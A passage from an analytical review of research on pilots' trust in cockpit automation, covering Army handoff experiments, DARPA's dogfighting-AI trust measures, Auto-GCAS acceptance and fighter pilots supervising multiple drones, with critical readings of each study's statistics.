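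| Radio | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Warning lights | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Fuel and tracking need constant attention, while the radio and lights need it only now and then, so the aviators' choices make sense.

The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. If an aviator handling four tasks at once would manage only 60% on the fuel task by hand, handing it over is the right choice at either level, so the similar use doesn't necessarily show poor trust calibration. The trials were also short, so the aviators may not have had time to notice the difference in reliability.

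Long use of automation was more strongly associated with aviators switching it on themselves (coefficient of 0.309) than with their accepting it after a prompt (0.193). Ranes and colleagues interpret this to mean that people rely more on automation when they are in control. However, a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, so automation that began with a prompt often started later and had less time left to run, which may be a simpler explanation.

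### Asking first or taking over

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, added an adaptive system to the same test and tried two handoff methods. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest that the aviator automate a task or take it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoff, the system moved tasks back and forth by itself, and the aviator could neither refuse nor turn anything on.

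They combined each method with two displays. The transparent display had a panel with a graph of the aviator's estimated workload, the thresholds for automating and returning tasks, and settings for adjusting how the system made its choices. The opaque display lacked this panel, but the switches were still visible. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying order. The automation was about 80% reliable throughout.

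The system estimated workload from the aviators' tasks, without sensing anything about the aviators themselves. Vogl and colleagues used an Army workload model to calculate in advance how demanding each of 192 task combinations would be, because they considered it infeasible for now to turn noisy body signals into decisions about who should do what. The software had the script for the session, so it could also predict workload five seconds ahead. This approach let the researchers study handoffs without worrying about faulty sensors, but it meant assuming that every aviator found the same combination equally hard.

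The researchers combined ten measures of workload into one statistical analysis, and did the same for situation awareness and trust. The table gives effect sizes as η² (eta squared), the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors and stable differences between people.

| Outcome | Display | Handoff method | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
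| Workload | η² = .35, p = .002 | η² = .07, p = .205 | η² = .29, p = .006 |
| Situation awareness | η² = .29, p = .005 | η² = .58, p < .001 | η² = .24, p = .012 |
| Trust | η² = .11, p = .098 | η² = .34, p = .002 | η² = .10, p = .131 |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency raised workload and that voluntary handoff improved awareness and trust calibration. They judged the opaque display with voluntary handoff the best combination overall and the transparent display with forced handoff the worst. They recommended that Army aircraft default to opaque displays and voluntary handoffs, offer explanations on demand, and force handoffs only in emergencies.

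The individual measures support only some of this:

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding (freeze probes) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
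| Anticipating (freeze probes) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

### The case for voluntary handoff

Voluntary handoff has the stronger support. Aviators scored much better on the radio task when they controlled the handoffs (η² = .65, p < .001). A forced handoff could presumably interrupt a radio message, and an aviator who had heard only half of it would struggle to finish the task.

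Participants also answered more questions about understanding correctly with voluntary handoff, but the questions may have favoured it. One example was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which people would remember better if they had flipped the switches themselves. On questions about what was currently happening, participants did somewhat worse with voluntary handoff (0.56 against 0.64, averaging the two displays).

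The evidence on trust is narrower than the overall result suggests. Neither aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust nor the time they spent using automation differed reliably between conditions. Only one of the seven trust measures, the time aviators spent looking at the fuel task while the software was running it, differed significantly by itself after correction for multiple tests. They spent about twice as long looking at it with forced handoff (η² = .28, p = .049).

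Vogl and colleagues treat this extra looking as a sign of distrust. But with forced handoff, the system could return the fuel task at any moment, so the aviators had reason to watch the tanks even if the software managed them well. The experiment also can't show that trust became better calibrated, because the automation was equally reliable in every session. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to vary the automation's reliability and see whether the aviators adjusted their trust.

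The forced condition was also unusually strict. The experiment compared full pilot control with none, so it provides little evidence about designs in between, such as a system that takes over a task but lets the pilot take it back with one button.

### Did transparency raise workload?

This finding is much less secure. Aviators gave nearly identical NASA-TLX ratings with both displays (61.4 for opaque and 61.0 for transparent, averaged across the two handoff methods). Their heart measurements, pupil size and workload ratings during the task did not differ significantly either.

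Only two of the ten workload measures showed an effect of transparency: multitasking efficiency (η² = .92) and the warning-light score (η² = .46). Vogl and colleagues write that transparency made both worse, but the averages they report are better with the transparent display. Their account of awareness is also inconsistent. They write that the opaque display helped aviators anticipate what would happen, but the average anticipation score was 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one. In their conclusion, they credit transparency with supporting anticipation.

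One possible explanation is a mix-up over signs. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and a reader who forgets this will get the result backwards. The combined workload score has a related weakness because it came from principal component analysis, which condenses many measures into a few components whose direction is arbitrary. Readers can't assume that a higher score means more workload unless someone has checked the direction of each component. If the printed averages are correct, the study is better evidence that the transparent display improved performance than that it raised workload.

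Even if the averages are wrong and the written conclusion is right, the result conflicts less with earlier research than it first appears. Transparency did not raise workload in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, but the display in that study gave students the reasons behind the plan they were judging, so reading it was part of doing the task well.

The panel in the Army test instead gave the system's reason for moving a task. It did not explain how to tune the radio or balance the fuel tanks, or indicate whether the automation was about to make a mistake. The aviators also had to divide their visual attention among four tasks, while the students could consider one decision at a time. It would not be surprising if the same amount of reading burdened the aviators more and helped them less. Even in the slower IMPACT task, Stowers and colleagues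 found that fuller displays lengthened response times.

Their backgrounds may matter too. Experienced aviators can probably tell without a graph when they are overloaded, whereas students choosing between unfamiliar plans have less experience to judge from. This is a guess, because no experiment has given both groups the same display and task.

The Munich researchers provide a closer comparison because they added explanations to their workload-adaptive system in simulated helicopter missions. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018), the system communicated in a more human-like way, which improved situation awareness. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020), the system explained both its help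 in the cockpit and its mission planning, using the three-level transparency model. Situation awareness and performance both improved.

These results make a general preference for opaque displays hard to justify. A permanent workload graph may well be a poor use of cockpit space, and explanations on demand are a sensible compromise. But even in the opaque condition, aviators could always see which tasks the software was running, and hiding that as well would probably be much worse.

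### Consent from an overloaded pilot

Voluntary handoff assumes that the pilot has time to consider the offer, but an adaptive system makes its offers when the pilot is overloaded. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators accept more prompts when their workload is high. This is good if the prompts are right, but a pilot who accepts every suggestion under pressure has no real control over what is automated. Neither Army study tested whether aviators would reject a bad prompt, such as one to automate the radio just before an important message.

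A pilot may also be too busy to respond. This is why the Munich system could finish a checklist or lower the landing gear without permission, and why Vogl and colleagues would allow forced handoffs in emergencies. It is harder to make the system recognise an emergency reliably. Taking over a checklist is easy to justify, but a system that changes the flight path on a false warning could put the aircraft in danger.

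Some designs mix the two methods. In summer 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had 19 commercial pilots test a display that divides tasks between the pilot and the assistance systems. According to DLR (2025), the display can assign tasks automatically, for example based on the pilot's performance, but the pilot can change the assignment.

A desktop test is a reasonable way to start comparing such designs because researchers can control exactly when each task arrives, but it leaves out a lot. In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, neither age nor flight hours predicted aviators' scores, so the test may not draw much on the skills pilots gain with experience. Participants also faced no consequences when the automation tuned the wrong radio channel.

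The Army expects pilots of its future helicopters to direct small air-launched drones while managing data from many sensors. In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, a report for the Army laboratory, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) recommend testing new aids for these pilots in realistic scenarios that include difficult and unusual cases, and using several complementary measures.

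The Munich group is working on harder versions of the problem. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's publication list, *Publikationen*, includes 2025 papers on recognising what a pilot intends to do, on a language-model dialogue system for helicopter cockpits, and on single-seat helicopters that command drones. A lone pilot would depend more on the software to catch mistakes such as a forgotten checklist, and would have no second pilot to help notice the software's errors.

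## Monitoring an aircraft that flies itself in a dogfight

The Munich helicopter assistant took over small jobs, such as a checklist or the landing gear. In a dogfight, where opposing pilots fight within sight of each other, software could fly the aircraft while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2020, set out to build such software and find out whether pilots would trust it.

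DARPA's *ACE* describes a division of labour in which the pilot might choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and the software would handle the manoeuvres and tactics of each engagement. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who worked on the trust research, said the pilot becomes a "fighter manager", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. Unlike a pilot who directs separate drones and can accept losing one, this pilot is inside the aircraft that the software is flying.

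DARPA wanted to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust, although calibrating trust can mean lowering it.

### Where a trusting pilot looks

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory did much of the trust research in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. Pilots worked on a battle-management task while their aircraft manoeuvred against an opponent. The researchers reasoned that a pilot who trusts the software will look inside at the task, while one who doesn't will keep looking out of the window or take over the controls. *Automating Flight Control* describes how they tracked where the pilot's head and eyes were pointed. DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled per disengagement. A disengagement is when a person takes control back from the software.

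Gaze is an imperfect measure, because pilots also look outside for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose two pilots have identical habits, and both look outside 60% of the time when the opponent is close and 10% when it is far away. In 100 seconds of fighting, the first pilot's opponent is close for 20 seconds and the second's for 80:

| | Time outside, opponent close | Time outside, opponent far | Share of fight spent looking outside |
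|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 12 s | 8 s | 20% |
| Second pilot | 48 s | 2 s | 50% |

The second pilot appears far less trusting, but only the fights differed, so researchers need to compare gaze at similar moments in the fights. In a thesis from the Iowa group, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower a monitoring pilot's workload. The factors included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's displays.

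The meaning of a look also depends on the cockpit. Gibbs and colleagues expected trusting drone operators to look longer at the most important parts of the screen, and distrustful ones to glance around erratically. In the Army multitasking test, Vogl and colleagues interpreted longer looks at an automated task as a sign of distrust. Both interpretations could be right, because an important display may show the operator's own work, the machine's work or both. Looks are relatively easy to interpret in the dogfight because the pilot's task is inside the cockpit and the opponent is outside. Still, a pilot may look out to understand the battle rather than to check the software.

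A count of disengagements is also an ambiguous measure of how well pilots judge the software. It includes both well-judged takeovers, made just before the software would have made a serious mistake, and misjudged ones, made while it was flying well.

### Nine pilots in live flight

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of these measures in the air. In an experiment with nine combat scenarios, nine evaluation pilots did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on the mission task.

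Highland and colleagues validated three possible real-time indicators of trust against traditional questionnaires. The indicators were disengagements, the pilot's workload, and a "cross-check ratio" of how much the pilot checked on the autonomy. The published abstract gives no correlations, so it does not show which indicator tracked trust best. Mission task performance is not one of the three, which makes sense because a pilot can trust the software completely and still find the task hard.

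Testing nine pilots can show that the equipment works in a manoeuvring jet, where laboratory results might not hold, but the sample is too small to establish how gaze relates to trust across pilots in general. If each pilot contributes one average score per measure, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach conventional statistical significance. Repeated flights give more data on each pilot but don't increase the number of pilots in the sample.

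Highland and colleagues also acknowledged that future work would have to separate the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. For now, a pilot who rarely looks outside might be relying appropriately on good software or failing to notice that it is about to lose the fight.

### Prompting the pilot to look

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested what they call an attention calibration system, which was meant to change how pilots divided their attention. Participants did combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres, with and without the system, while the researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

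All three changes are what a designer would want. The drop in workload from help with monitoring is particularly encouraging, since extra cues could easily have added to it. But the public abstract contains no sample size or effect sizes and does not describe the cues, so the gains could be large or barely noticeable.

Workload may also have been lower because pilots relied on the cues, as well as on the autopilot, and stopped deciding for themselves when to look outside, as pilots without cues must. A pilot who does this will miss any problem for which no cue appears, which is an omission error. To test this explanation, the experimenters would have to leave out some cues when they were needed and see whether pilots looked anyway.

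The dogfight prototype with the estimated chance of winning also came from this programme. The company SoarTech built it in virtual reality, and Taylor describes two more of its cues. One showed whether the software classified the aircraft as on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Pilots found it useful, though some wanted to see it only when on the defensive. The other showed the direction and force of the next turn, with a spoken warning before a violent one. It wasn't fully working during the evaluation, and the designers expected it to matter more in a real aircraft, where the pilot feels the turn.

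### Simulated autonomy

Smith and Schnell's participants flew real manoeuvres, but the autonomy was simulated. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI in the L-29 generated control inputs, which a safety pilot in the cockpit carried out.

This is a sensible way to study trust without risking lives, and it exposes pilots to forces that a desktop test cannot reproduce. But it also changes what they are trusting, because a pilot who knows that a colleague has the controls may feel free to look inside the cockpit, confident that the colleague would never fly into the ground. The safety pilot also prevents the errors that would matter most, such as a turn towards a collision. Neither experiment can therefore show how pilots would behave with software that had sole control.

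AI has since flown a real fighter. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) describes tests in which AI algorithms controlled a modified F-16 in a dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said that the AI agents "performed well in general" (Breaking Defense, 2024). Repeating the attention experiment in such an aircraft would be a much better test of trust.

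### Higher trust and better calibration

The higher trust that Smith and Schnell found is an improvement only if pilots began by trusting the software too little. That may well have been the case, since test pilots tend to start out sceptical. As with the Army handoff experiment, a test of calibration would have to compare pilots' trust in good and poor software. In the invented scores below, pilots rate their trust from 1 to 7:

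| | Trust in good software | Trust in poor software | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Cues that make pilots more confident in general | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Cues that help pilots tell good from poor | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

The cues in the last row were the only ones that improved calibration, though they lowered average trust. An experimenter who looked only at average trust would instead choose the cues in the second row, which did not help pilots tell the two kinds of software apart. Taylor makes the same point about dogfight displays, which must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the software less.

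The better task performance is also consistent with overtrust. Pilots who stop watching the software have more time for other tasks, so their scores will rise until the software makes a serious mistake. If the simulated autonomy never made one, overtrust would not have lowered their scores.

### Why F-16 pilots turned off ground warnings

The Air Force has years of experience with software that takes the controls from fighter pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls an F-16 up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such crashes happen when a pilot becomes disoriented, is absorbed in something else or passes out in a hard turn. They account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

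Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain why this was not enough. Frequent false alarms led pilots to switch the warnings off. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a disoriented one might pull the wrong way. A 2005–06 Defense Department study found that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed despite the many warning systems the services had added.

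Work on an automatic system had begun in 1984, but pilots were not eager to have it. It met "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed good pilots don't crash and so don't need such help. Several test pilots thought it would benefit their colleagues but did not mention themselves. There were also false rumours of the system failing on aircraft that did not carry it.

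### A limit on nuisance activations

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose, because pilots can turn the system off if it gets in their way. Suppose one design could prevent all of 100 crashes but interfered so often that half the pilots switched it off. It would prevent about 50, while a design that was 98% effective and never annoyed pilots would prevent 98.

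To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but time was a better measure. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a maximum-effort pull-up would clear the ground.

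This limit also explains why better warnings could not solve the problem. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react and begin a proper recovery, but a warning that leaves more than 1.5 seconds comes too early to be acceptable. Automatic recovery does not have to wait for the pilot to react.

Auto-GCAS works out the aircraft's position over a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares the path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

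### What the test pilots said

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most about the absence of false alarms. They also trusted the collision avoidance system because it had performed reliably in tests and because its pull-up was the same manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves. A dogfighting agent could lack this familiarity if it finds effective manoeuvres that no pilot would choose.

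Koltai and colleagues, who worked on the same project, asked the pilots to plot their trust in the system against its capability. The eleven who did so typically began by trusting it less than its capability warranted and ended only slightly below that level. Koltai and colleagues call this remaining caution healthy scepticism.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability. A pilot who badly overestimated the system could still mark a point on the line. The pilots had also helped develop or test Auto-GCAS, which may have made them favour it. On a scale of automation from 1 to 10, 64% were comfortable with level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. Those with the least exposure to the system chose the lowest levels.

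The interviews also revealed a risk of overtrust. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. The concern centred on two arrowheads that appear at the sides of the head-up display as the ground gets close and meet in the middle when the automatic pull-up begins. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up before the system does, but could also use them to judge how much room is left and fly closer to the ground in combat. Pilots from developmental testing generally wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those from operational testing wanted them on.

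### Trust after the first saves

By late 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That is a strong record, but even if the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560.

The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in separate ground collisions that November and December, and the system saved two others within its first four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the aircraft recovered by itself (*Fruits of Labor*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, one more of each than the Air Force Research Laboratory's count.

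Auto-GCAS saves are unusually persuasive because everyone can see what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a diving jet, for example, would not have recovered. But saves are also rare, with Air Combat Command reporting only four by 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the system. Most pilots who trusted it because of its saves were therefore relying on other people's experience.

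Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, partly because it had saved lives. An activation did not seem to harm a pilot's reputation, which matters because some people in the profession saw the crashes it prevents as a sign of weakness. The arrowheads again seemed able to change how pilots flew.

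*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how much they used it. Neither study can separate the effect of the saves from that of the nuisance limit. The interviews with the test pilots are good evidence that the limit came first, because those pilots trusted the system before it had saved anyone in service.

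### How much carries over to a dogfight

Auto-GCAS has a much easier job than software that fights. It acts briefly and rarely, and nobody has to supervise it while it acts.

| | Auto-GCAS | Dogfighting software |
|---|---|---|
| In control | For a moment, in an emergency | Throughout the fight |
| Pilot's role | None until control returns | Manage the battle and decide whether to take over |
| What counts as success | The aircraft misses the ground | Depends on the opponent and the wider battle |
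| A needless takeover | The system pulls up when the pilot was safe | The pilot takes over when the software was flying well |

It would be hard to give dogfighting software an equally convincing record of saves, because if an aircraft survives a fight, nobody knows whether the pilot would have survived it too. Designers can still use the method behind the nuisance limit, which was to let pilots show in flight when they wanted an intervention and then build the system around those preferences. For an attention cue, this could mean recording when experienced pilots choose to look outside and prompting only pilots who have waited much longer than that.

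An attention cue is still a warning, though, and has the same limits that made the ground warnings fail. It can raise false alarms, and it takes time to work. The 2-second figure applies to a pilot who already knows what the aircraft is doing. A pilot absorbed in a battle map has to look up, find the opponent and understand the fight before taking over, which presumably takes longer. Cues may help with problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual loss of position, but a sudden error near the ground or another aircraft needs an automatic safeguard. The ACE team put considerable work into safety algorithms for its AI pilot, according to Breaking Defense.

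## Fighter pilots commanding four drones in simulators

Unlike a pilot monitoring one dogfighting program, a pilot commanding four collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has to decide how far to trust each drone and whether a mistake by one is a reason to doubt the other three. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and CAE, a company that makes training systems, have studied this job in cockpit simulators.

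### Trust that spreads between drones

In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper contrast two theories of how people judge several machines at once. In component-specific trust, the operator judges each machine on its own record, while in system-wide trust, the operator forms one opinion of the group, so one machine's errors lower trust in the others. Researchers call this the pull-down or contagion effect. In Lee and See's terms, system-wide trust lacks specificity.

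In an invented example, four drones each label 20 contacts. Drone 1 is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right, so 6 of the 80 labels are wrong. Checking a label takes 20 seconds.

| What the operator checks | Checks | Time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only drone 1's labels | 20 | 400 s | 6 |
| Five labels from each drone | 20 | 400 s | 1.5 on average |
| Every label | 80 | 1,600 s | 6 |

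An operator who knows only that "the drones" are right 92.5% of the time has no reason to prefer the first strategy.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found early evidence for system-wide trust in a simple task. They had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants seemed to merge their experience of both into a single estimate of reliability. The tracking task may have left them too busy to judge each aid separately. A later experiment dropped that task, added more aids and told some participants how well the aids were doing. The information improved their performance, but system-wide trust persisted in almost every condition.

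Shaw's experiment with four simulated drones gave a more mixed result. Students who knew each drone's accuracy trusted the inaccurate one least. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) appear to describe the same experiment in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, and they report that participants with this information also rated the other drones as less trustworthy when one was inaccurate. These participants checked more labels and spent longer on them, although the other three drones were always right. The findings are compatible, because an operator can trust the inaccurate drone least and still trust the others less than if it had not been there.

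A pilot is sometimes right to let distrust of one drone spread to the others. Suppose four drones run the same classifier and drone 1 mistakes a decoy for a radar. The others would probably make the same mistake in the same conditions, so the pilot should trust all four less. If drone 1 has a damaged sensor instead, its errors are no reason to doubt the rest. A pilot in combat would therefore need to know why a drone had failed. Shaw acknowledges that judging each drone separately may be better only when the drones differ. The student experiments gave each aid its own fixed accuracy, so any spread of distrust counted as an error.

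### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons, who had earlier interviewed test pilots about automatic ground collision avoidance, wanted to know whether the pull-down effect would appear in professional pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the resulting experiment. Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each completed six trials in an immersive cockpit simulator. They watched four CCAs for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one to strike a ground target.

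In four of the six trials, one drone was faulty. According to Mator and Piper, who worked on the study, it lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each trial, the pilots said which drone had erred, if any, and used 7-point scales to rate their trust in the drones and the mental demand of working with them.

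Each pilot therefore encountered 24 drones: 4 faulty ones, 12 sound ones flying beside a faulty one, and 8 sound ones in trials without a fault. Pilots did not trust the 12 significantly less than the 8, so the experiment did not show that distrust of a faulty drone spreads to the rest of its formation. Pilots found the faulty drones more mentally demanding than the sound ones.

Dolan attributes the result to the pilots' expertise. This may be right, since fighter pilots are used to judging the members of a formation individually. But no students did the same task, and the experiment differed from the student experiments in other ways that could explain the result.

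The most important difference from the student experiment with four drones is that every pilot knew which drone had failed, either because they had spotted the lag themselves or because the air battle manager had told them. Among the students, only those given accuracy figures and feedback distinguished between the drones. The pilots' expertise may have mattered less than having a fault that anyone could see.

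The fault was also mild. A drone that falls behind and catches up is less serious than one that attacks the wrong target, and a pilot could reasonably see the delay as a problem with that drone alone. Naming the faulty drone just before rating trust may also have encouraged pilots to separate it from the rest.

The design could also have hidden some contagion. If a fault in one trial made a pilot warier of drones in general, that wariness could have lowered trust in the 8 sound drones in the trials without faults as well as in the 12. The comparison would then show little difference even though distrust had spread. Comparing the pilots with a group that never saw a fault would avoid this problem.

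The pilots' choice of drone for the strike cannot replace such a comparison, because they had to pick one of the four. A pilot who had lost some confidence in all of them would still choose a sound one.

Pilots who trusted a drone more also reported a lower workload. Dolan sees this as a hint that trust could make supervising drones less mentally demanding. A simpler explanation is that the fault affected both, since a lagging drone gives the pilot more to do and less reason to trust it. If so, raising trust without fixing the drone would not reduce workload.

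Lyons cautioned that this was one small study and needed replication. A sample of thirteen pilots is large enough to show that the pull-down effect does not overwhelm everyone, but too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Mixed and identical drones

Lyons and colleagues also varied whether the four drones were of one type or two, in case pilots found it easier to judge different-looking drones separately. In some trials, all four were called SNAKE or all four LION, and in others there were two of each. The mix of types made no significant difference to trust. Lyons was surprised, but thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about drone types.

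In the laboratory's 2025 follow-up, fighter pilots flew two missions of 60 to 90 minutes in the same type of simulator. They had to destroy a series of ground targets, using the most suitable of their four CCA drones for each, and leave before an enemy interceptor arrived. In one mission, the drones were identical, with full fuel and a full set of weapons. In the other, they had limited fuel and different weapons; one might carry only bombs and another only guns and missiles. The mixed drones also had different names, such as ADDER and COBRA.

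Experienced operators in a 2023 war game preferred mixed formations, partly because they could combine cheap, expendable drones with more capable ones. But a pilot then has to remember what each drone can do, which could add to workload.

Seven of a planned 16 pilots had finished by the time of publication. Their ratings of mental demand, one of the six NASA-TLX scales, did not differ significantly between the missions (estimated difference .07, 95% interval −.09 to .21). The researchers called this reassuring. They also noted that the identical drones used up fuel and weapons during the mission, so they may have come to resemble the mixed ones.

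### Borrowing data from earlier pilots

Because there were only seven pilots, the researchers used a Bayesian analysis to add evidence from the 2024 experiment. Such an analysis starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible value seemed before the new data. It then combines the prior with the new data to produce a posterior, the updated probabilities. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right.

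When both sets of evidence are roughly bell-shaped, the combined estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise one. If the earlier study estimated a difference of d₁ with standard error s₁, and the new one d₂ with standard error s₂, then

combined estimate = (d₁ ÷ s₁² + d₂ ÷ s₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₁² + 1 ÷ s₂²).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier study found no difference (standard error 0.3) and the new one found that mixed drones raised workload by 0.8 points (standard error 0.4):

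| Evidence | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | 0.00 | −0.59 to 0.59 |
| New study | 0.80 | 0.02 to 1.58 |
| Both combined | 0.29 | −0.18 to 0.76 |

The new study alone suggests that mixed drones are harder to manage. Combined with the earlier one, it no longer does.

That result is correct if both studies measured the same thing, and the method suits a field where fighter pilots are hard to recruit. Researchers usually give students a simpler task instead, which may remove the difficulty they want to study. But the 2024 drones differed from one another mostly in name, while the 2025 drones had different weapons and limited fuel. Mator and Piper's workload question for the earlier study also asked about working with a particular drone, whereas the later pilots rated a whole mission. If changing the names added no work but changing the weapons does, a prior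 from the first experiment will pull the second experiment's estimate towards zero.

Because of a data-entry error, the pilots in the follow-up also rated workload on a different scale, from 1 to 5 instead of from 1 to 7 as in 2024. The researchers rescaled the new ratings to match. If they stretched the scale evenly, the five possible ratings became 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. One pilot rating one mission a single step higher would then shift the average difference among seven pilots by 1.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.21, as much as the upper end of the published interval. Rescaling also can't recover detail lost on the shorter scale, since a pilot who would have marked 5 and 6 on the longer one might have marked 4 both times.

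A statistically insignificant result does not show that two conditions are the same. To show that, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, perhaps half a point, and then find that the interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. If the published interval is accurate, it easily passes this test, because it excludes any difference much larger than a fifth of a point.

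Seven pilots alone cannot provide such precision. If the difference between a pilot's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the average difference across seven pilots has a 95% margin of about ±0.9 points. With the planned 16, the margin would still be about ±0.5. Pooling all 20 pilots, with one difference each, would produce an interval as narrow as the published one only if the standard deviation were about a third of a point, which would require nearly every pilot to rate both kinds of mission the same.

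The narrow interval therefore probably results largely from the prior and the model. The published description of the model includes drone similarity but no term for individual pilots. If the prior treated several ratings from one pilot in 2024 as ratings from different pilots, it would have been too narrow. The software drew 4,000 random samples to calculate the posterior, and the calculation passed a standard convergence check, but drawing more samples does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few pilots.

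The follow-up is best seen as a demonstration of a useful method. It provides little evidence either way about whether mixed drones will overload pilots.

### Radars and decoys in an F-16 simulator

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested wrong targeting advice with 28 people in an F-16 simulator. Neither laboratory experiment had focused on such advice. Half the participants were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. CAE ran and funded the study.

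Participants flew four missions of up to 15 minutes each to find and destroy enemy air defences. They controlled four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. Each mission had five radar tracks, some from real targets and some from decoys. For each track, the tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each drone's data to check the score.

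The experimenters controlled whether the scores were right. They also tried to vary workload with fishing boats. In two of the missions, some of the boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around the areas where the boats could detect them.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, using the same running measure that Hartzler and colleagues used in the tornado search-and-rescue task. They could change the rating at any time, and after 45 seconds the tablet flashed to prompt a new one.

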